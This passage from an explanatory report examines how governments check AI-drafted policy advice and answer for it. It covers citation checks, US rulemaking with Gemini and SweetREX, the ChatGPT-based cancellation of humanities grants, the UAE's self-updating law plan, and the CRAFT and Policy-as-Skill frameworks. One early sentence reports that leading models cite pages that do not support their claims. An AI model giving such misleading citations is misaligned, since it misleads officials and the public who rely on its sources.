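| Is the evidence a fair selection? | Searches again without using the briefing's list, and compares the results | Days, with help from a researcher or librarian |
| Does the recommendation follow? | Asks whether the effect would hold at home, what it would cost and which goals it serves | An hour for obvious gaps. The rest needs specialists, and a minister for the goals |

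Software can do much of the first check, but passing it establishes little. Onweller and colleagues found that many of the pages cited by leading models didn't support the claims they were cited for, even though nearly all the links worked.

An official with one hour left for the second check should start with the claims that would change the recommendation if they were false. In this briefing, these might be the subsidy's effect on employment, its cost per job and the claim that training works less well. Dates in the background section can be checked later. The official should also include claims that sound right, because people tend to check what surprises them, as AVA's users did.

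For the third check, even a perfect set of citations is no help, because the missing studies aren't on the list. A second search can estimate how many are missing. If the briefing cites $n_1$ evaluations of wage subsidies, a colleague working independently finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both lists, the total number of such evaluations is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}.$$

Ecologists use this formula to estimate animal populations. With 20 evaluations in the briefing, 15 in the second search and six in both, the total would be about 50, so the briefing would cover 40% of them. If both searches tend to find the same famous studies, the overlap will be too large and the real total will be higher than 50.

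The colleague should then read the nine evaluations that the briefing left out. If 15 of the briefing's 20 evaluations favour the subsidy and only two of these nine do, the selection has probably biased the result. If the proportions are similar, the briefing may be fair even though incomplete. Someone who already supports the subsidy shouldn't run this search, given what the Dutch experiments found about advice that fits people's beliefs.

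A generalist can do part of the fourth check. If the briefing's promise of lower unemployment rests entirely on studies of how many people employers hired, an attentive reader can notice that the hiring may not have reduced unemployment, since subsidised workers could have replaced others. A labour economist is needed to judge how large that effect would be, and the minister has to decide whether jobs for graduates matter as much as jobs for school leavers.

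### What "a human reviewed it" establishes

South Africa's draft passed from its drafters through internal review, a minister's office and Cabinet, and still failed the easiest of these checks. Each group may have assumed that another had checked the references. Malatsi accepted that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge", and committee members doubted that only two officials were to blame.

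Readers who are told only that a human reviewed a document therefore learn that somebody could have objected and didn't, but not what the reviewer looked at or whether they had the time or knowledge to find a fault. A more useful statement for the labour ministry's briefing would be: "A. Jansen looked up all 40 references and compared the eight figures behind the recommendation with their sources. Nobody repeated the search. A labour economist reviewed the predicted effect." A minister who reads this can see that nobody has checked the selection of evidence, and can decide whether to wait for a second search.

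South Africa's department plans to require staff to disclose their use of AI. With such a disclosure, reviewers would have known to take more care, but the rule depends on staff being honest about something that 16 of the 45 American legislators wouldn't discuss. Jordan-Dyani also wants stronger verification that doesn't depend on disclosure. Looking up every reference in every document would provide that and takes little work. It would also catch fake references copied from another government's report.

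## AI in rulemaking in the United States and the United Arab Emirates: who answers for the result

A rule from a US federal agency has the force of law, unlike South Africa's draft AI policy, which the minister could withdraw because it bound nobody. Congress passes a statute on, for example, vehicle safety, and an agency such as the Department of Transportation writes the detailed requirements. Several agencies have begun to use language models for this work. People harmed by a rule can go to court and demand the agency's reasons, so the agency may one day have to explain what its model did.

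### What US agencies have done

The most ambitious plan came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led. In a presentation that leaked in July 2025, DOGE proposed using AI to repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, report that DOGE promised to save 93% of staff hours and allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal. They work for Governing for Impact, an advocacy group that opposes handing rulemaking to AI. When they wrote, the large number of repeals that DOGE expected had not happened.

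DOGE also had SweetREX, a tool created by a third-year economics undergraduate. Yale Journal on Regulation's *FAR from the APA* describes its use at two agencies. ProPublica revealed that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, covers tools that sort public comments. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) describes another at the Treasury.

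| Agency | Tool | Step | How the public learnt of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Gemini | Drafting proposed rules, including an unpublished aviation rule | Staff and internal records |
| Transportation | AI agents | Sorting comments and detecting their tone | The department's AI plans |
| Housing and Urban Development | SweetREX | Reviewing more than 1,000 sections of rules | DOGE's leaked slides |
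| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | SweetREX | Reportedly writing every repeal | DOGE's leaked slides |
| Treasury | Unnamed | Finding rules to repeal and drafting the documents | The Treasury's own report |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | A generative AI tool | Judging whether each comment supports or opposes a rule | Press report |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Unnamed | Sorting comments under human supervision | The agency's announcement |

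The two SweetREX entries have the weakest evidence because they rely on DOGE's account of its own tool. The sections it reviewed were also not necessarily repealed, and staff may have rewritten the drafts.

A law Congress passed in 2022 requires US federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses (Skerry, 2026, *Don't Believe the Hype*). An inventory entry describes a tool but needn't identify the rules staff used it on, so someone reading a proposed rule can't tell from the inventory whether a model helped to write it.

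Two lawsuits have sought more detail. The law firm Mintz (2025) reports that the Democracy Forward Foundation sued four federal bodies on 1 October 2025 for records on AI in rulemaking. Another group filed *National Student Legal Defense Network v. U.S. Department of Education* (2025) after the department failed to answer a request about AI and public comments. Both suits are about access to records, not whether a rule is lawful.

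### The case for speed and consistency

Complex rules can take years to write, and delaying a good safety rule can lead to deaths. At a meeting that ProPublica described, the Transportation Department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said Gemini should produce a draft in 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. At an earlier demonstration, the presenter told staff Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work.

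Faster drafting doesn't shorten the White House review, though, which can take up to 90 days, or the public comment period, which usually takes another 30 to 60. One person who attended the demonstration said the document Gemini produced also seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself. Zerzan said the department didn't need "a very good rule" and wanted "good enough". The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people were left to find mistakes.

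The argument is stronger for public comments, since a controversial rule can attract thousands of them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is working with federal agencies on such tools. It argues that AI agents can recognise duplicate comments even when they are worded differently, and pick out those that need a reply. A model can also apply one instruction to every comment, whereas 20 human readers will probably each interpret it slightly differently. This consistency is an advantage, but a model that misreads one kind of objection may misread it every time.

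Agencies can measure that risk. Ascher suggests running the model on comments from an old rulemaking and comparing its summary with the one staff wrote at the time. As a general rule, he says, an agency shouldn't use a model where checking the output takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check that a rule fits one court decision, for example, but would have to redo the research to confirm that it fits all relevant decisions. DOGE's plan allowed 0.01 seconds of review per comment, or 100 seconds for 10,000 comments.

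### What a court asks of a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the procedure, with narrow exceptions. As the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) explains, the agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, and then issues a final rule that responds to the significant ones. Anyone the rule harms can then ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious".

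The Supreme Court set out this test in 1983 in a case about car safety. The Reagan administration had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because carmakers planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The insurer State Farm sued and won. The Court held that even if the belts were useless, the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must therefore give reasons for repealing a rule, just as it must for making one, and it can lose in court for failing to consider an obvious option.

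Under the *State Farm* test, a rule is arbitrary if the agency

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider,
- failed to consider an important aspect of the problem,
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or
- gave one too implausible to reflect expertise or a difference of view.

The judges ask whether the agency made a reasonable choice and explained it reasonably, not whether it chose the best option. They consider only the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers can't supply a better explanation later. They judge those reasons against the administrative record, which is the material the agency had before it when it decided.

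### A challenge to a rule that a model ranked first

Suppose the Department of Transportation wants to reduce deaths in crashes with heavy lorries. An analyst gives a model 300 studies and asks it to rank three options: speed limiters, automatic braking and side guards. The model ranks speed limiters first, and the department proposes to require them. A haulage company objects because it would have to pay to fit them to its whole fleet.

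The company can first challenge the proposal during the comment period. To do so, it needs to know what the department relied on, and courts have long expected agencies to disclose the technical studies behind a proposal. If the department discloses the ranking, the company might point out that the model omitted a trial in which speed limiters increased rear-end collisions. The department would have to answer that comment because it is significant. Ascher and Lewis cite an appeals court's warning that officials who depend on "severely skewed" staff summaries may fail in their duty to consider comments. Relying on a bad summary by a model could create the same problem.

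After the final rule, the company sues. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency must explain how it chose and prompted its model, how it validated the output, and why it considers the results reliable. They base this on older cases about mathematical models, in which courts required agencies to explain their assumptions and methods. The comparison is reasonable, but a court might not treat a chatbot that helped with background research the same way as a model that produced the key estimate.

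Missing records would hurt the department in different ways:

| Missing item | What the company could argue | What the department could no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The analyst told the model to favour cheap options, although the statute puts safety first | That the ranking used only factors Congress allowed |
| Source | The study behind the main estimate doesn't exist or found something else | That the evidence supports the explanation |
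| Model version | A different model, or the same one on another day, ranks braking first | How the ranking arose, or whether it was stable |
| List of options | The model never considered a combination of braking and side guards | That it considered the obvious alternatives |
| Notes of human review | Officials approved whatever came first | That an official weighed the evidence |

The model version matters because suppliers retire models, as Anthropic did with the one Powdthavee and Geiger used. The same version can also give a different answer on a second run, so the department should save the original output. It could also run the ranking ten times before deciding. If speed limiters came first every time, that would be some evidence of stability, though not of accuracy. If they came first in only six runs, officials would know that the choice was close and that they had to rely more on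 their own reasons.

The department's best defence is an explanation that doesn't depend on the ranking. If engineers read the main studies themselves, compared the three options and explained why speed limiters would save more lives, a flaw in the model's list might not matter. But officials must have acted on those reasons. If they picked the top option and then asked the model to write a justification, the company could argue that the reasons were contrived. Courts have rejected agency decisions on that ground before.

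The company may never learn that a model was involved. Agencies usually leave internal drafts and advice out of the record, and might treat prompts the same way. Courts rarely let challengers in APA cases question officials under oath. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) summarises a proposal by a researcher named Thevenard that agencies publish their prompts and methods when they use AI on comments. People could then object before a rule takes effect, without having to guess how the agency reached it.

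### The ruling on ChatGPT and humanities grants

The closest ruling so far concerns grants. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over \$100 million. In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) that the cancellations were unlawful.

Two DOGE staff members had reviewed the grants. One of them pasted short descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters. The staff member didn't define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. One project it flagged was a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city governments. The explanation mentioned waste management and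 infrastructure codes, and ended with "#DEI".

Every description got the same question, so the process was consistent in one sense, but the question was vague. The reviewers didn't read the grant applications either.

The endowment's acting chair, Michael McDonald, received the resulting list without knowing that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons. He objected to cancelling projects where the stated reason showed no link to DEI, but told the DOGE staff that it was their decision. They rejected his advice. McMahon found that the DOGE staff had made the decisions without legal authority, and that the cancellations violated the rights to free speech and equal protection.

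The government argued that any discrimination in the classifications was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. The government couldn't name any grant that the reviewer had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

The ruling gives agencies no detailed guidance on how to use a model in rulemaking. The plaintiffs had also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, but that is not among McMahon's three grounds. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, still concludes that an agency that adopts a model's output when making rules has to answer for it, which follows fairly directly from McMahon's reasoning. How much an agency must disclose about the model remains open.

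The plaintiffs could prove what had happened because they had emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, but a company that challenges an ordinary rule may have only the record the agency compiled.

### The UAE's plan for laws that update themselves

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office. It announced that the office would build an AI system that maps all federal and local laws and links them to court rulings, government procedures and public services. The system would track the laws' effects on people and the economy every day and regularly propose amendments. It would also draw on research centres abroad to compare the UAE's laws with policies elsewhere.

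The announcement describes a new office and a plan for what it should build. The cabinet forecast that the system would make lawmaking up to 70% faster, cutting a ten-month process to three months. The announcement included no test of whether the system could find the right laws, measure their effects or write a sound amendment. It therefore shows only what the cabinet hoped to achieve, and later claims about the system would need to be supported by results from actual laws.

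A map of which laws refer to each other would be useful, and lawyers could check the links. Measuring the laws' effects is much harder, for the same reason as with Policy4OOD. If company registrations rise after the UAE relaxes its rules on foreign ownership, daily tracking won't show whether the new law or a higher oil price caused the increase. A confident proposal to relax the rules further could then be based on an effect that the first change never had.

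The UAE also gives outsiders fewer ways to contest a proposal. In the United States, the agency normally has to publish its draft, answer comments and defend the final rule in court. In the UAE, federal bills go to the Federal National Council, an advisory assembly of 40 members, half of them appointed by the rulers of the seven emirates. The Council can suggest changes, but the President can enact a law over its objections with the approval of the Supreme Council, which consists of the seven rulers. If an emirate challenges a law or another court refers the question, the Federal Supreme Court can review whether the law is constitutional, which is a separate question from whether the evidence for it was sound.

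The government could fill much of this gap voluntarily. It could publish the text of each amendment the system proposes, along with the claimed effect, the data behind it and the name of the official who accepted the amendment. Companies and residents could then point out mistakes before the law changed.

### Whether AI laws cover advice to ministers

Other governments have rules on public sector AI, but these mainly protect people from bad decisions about them as individuals.

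| | What it covers | Scoring one person's benefit claim | Ranking policies for a minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk list | Specified uses, in areas such as policing, migration, hiring and public benefits | Covered | Not on the list |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients | Covered | Generally outside |
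| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Tools that significantly influence decisions with public effect, or deal directly with the public | Covered | Possibly covered |

The section of the EU list closest to covering policy advice is the one on justice and democracy, which includes AI that helps judges interpret the law and AI meant to influence how people vote, but not AI that helps a ministry choose or draft a policy. A system on the list needs risk management, logs and human oversight. The high-risk rules require none of these for software that ranks youth employment schemes, even though its advice could affect far more people than a single benefit decision.

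Another part of the AI Act does apply to some policy documents. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. Disclosure isn't required if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A ministry would usually claim to meet both conditions, but the South African case showed that a review can miss even invented sources.

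Canada's directive, which GPT-4o had to code in the STIP Compass pilot, requires an assessment of the system's likely impact and gives the people affected an explanation and a way to challenge the result. These protections work for someone who has lost a benefit, but a minister's choice between wage subsidies and training has no single client who could ask for an explanation.

The British standard is the broadest, because a ranking that strongly influences a national policy could count as influencing a decision with public effect. But a department might reasonably regard the ranking as background research instead. Where the standard applies, the department publishes a record of who is responsible for the tool and how it works in general, which wouldn't show the prompt or sources behind a particular recommendation.

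One reason for this gap is that parliaments and voters are supposed to hold ministers to account for general policies, but they can do so only if they know how the advice came about. All three systems could add a simple duty to disclose when a model has selected or ranked the options in a published policy.

### CRAFT: five principles without a test

Fourie and colleagues propose five principles for this kind of work: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency (CRAFT). They based the principles on expert input from a university webinar and on research literature, and they report no trial in a government office.

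Control means a ministry decides what to use a model for, chooses the model and its infrastructure deliberately, and can still work without it. Rigour means checking the output against original sources. Accountability means a named person answers for each decision. Fairness requires staff to ask whom the model has left out and to find the missing information elsewhere. Transparency means disclosing where and how staff used the model, in more detail when it shaped the substance than when it only corrected the grammar.

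These demands are sensible, and the South African drafters would have failed those for rigour and transparency. But the demand for rigour conflicts with the main reason for using a model, which is to search more text than staff can read. Staff can check the 40 sources in a briefing but not the 4,000 documents the model rejected, and CRAFT has no rule for sampling those.

The principles also don't specify how many claims to check, what error rate is too high or what happens when staff ignore the principles. Fourie and colleagues follow their own advice by disclosing that a model helped to collect and synthesise sources, drafted their summary table and helped with the final editing. Readers can use this disclosure to judge how far to trust the text, but a company challenging an American rule would need more information, including the prompts and outputs.

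### Policy-as-Skill: fixed rules and an audit trail

*Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) builds similar requirements into software by packaging each task as a "skill" with a version number. The skill specifies which documents the model may search, what evidence it needs, which answers it may give and when a person must review the case. It also sets out what happens when evidence is missing and which details are logged, such as the sources, the time and the policy version. An optional controller applies fixed rules that can overrule the model.

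"Policy" here mostly means an organisation's rules, such as those on data protection or buying cloud services. The system decides whether a proposed action is prohibited, is allowed under conditions or needs review. The researchers tested it on 600 cases using 11 short policies, many of them invented. The test used a small Google model, Gemma 4 E2B. One expert wrote the correct answers, and the researchers had used the same cases while developing the system.

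A quarter of the cases contained conflicting policies, and the correct answer to all of these was "needs review". The last row of the table, calculated from the published totals, shows the result if software sent every case to a person without reading it. Review F1 is a separate score for deciding whether a person must look at the case.

| Method | Correct decisions | Correct, leaving out the conflict cases | Review F1 |
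|---|---|---|---|
| Model with retrieval | 49.8% | 50.4% | 0.695 |
| Policy-as-Skill with audit trail | 53.8% | 58.2% | 0.854 |
| The same with fixed rules | 61.2% | 48.2% | 0.820 |
| Everything to a person | 45.3% | 27.1% | 0.860 |

The version with the audit trail made somewhat better decisions than ordinary retrieval. Sending all 600 cases to a person would have earned a slightly higher review score than this version did, because 453 of them needed review. Although its review score appears to be a large improvement, the test therefore provides little evidence that the system can tell which cases officials can safely skip.

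The fixed rules raised overall accuracy almost entirely because they got all the conflict cases right, but accuracy on risk classification fell from 70.7% to 47.3%. The rules changed the decision in 401 cases, correcting 181 errors and turning 137 correct decisions into wrong ones. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues sensibly conclude that fixed rules suit clear requirements, such as a ban or a missing document, and shouldn't override the model everywhere.

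The audit trail scored 100% for completeness, although 46% of the decisions in that version were wrong. A complete log lets an investigator reconstruct a mistake but doesn't prevent it. In the lorry case, the court could use such a log to find the sources and model version, but not to find good reasons for choosing speed limiters, since no written rule determines which safety measure is best.

The two proposals work better together than separately, because CRAFT names a person who must answer for the result and Policy-as-Skill gives that person a record to use in explaining it. Neither tests whether a recommended policy would work. A larger model would probably improve the decisions but still leave that untested.

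### Dividing the responsibility

A ministry can divide responsibility according to what each person controls:

| Who | What they control | What they should answer for | What they should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The software, its settings and updates | Claims about performance, and warning of changes | Test results and version history |
| Analyst | The question, prompt and sources | Whether the claims match the sources, and disclosure of AI use | Prompts, outputs and corrections |
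| Senior official | Staff, time and the checking process | Whether the right people made the right checks | A list of who checked what |
| Minister or agency head | Goals, weights and the final choice | The decision and the public reasons for it | The options and why the others lost |

Contracts can make a vendor's share of the responsibility enforceable. Deloitte, for instance, repaid part of its fee for the Australian report. But a model's developer may disclaim liability in its standard terms, so a ministry should negotiate liability before it relies on the tool. A vendor shouldn't have to answer for the choice of policy, because it has no public authority to make that choice.

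The division also fails if the person at the top lacks information or power. McDonald headed his agency, but he did not know how the reasons had been written and did not believe he could refuse.

Suppose the labour ministry's wage subsidy fails. If the briefing misquoted a figure from an evaluation, the analyst should explain why nobody compared it with the source. If the analyst had one hour to check 40 sources, the senior official should explain the deadline. If the vendor replaced the model without warning, the vendor should answer for that under the contract. The minister still has to explain to parliament why the government chose the subsidy, including why it trusted the briefing.
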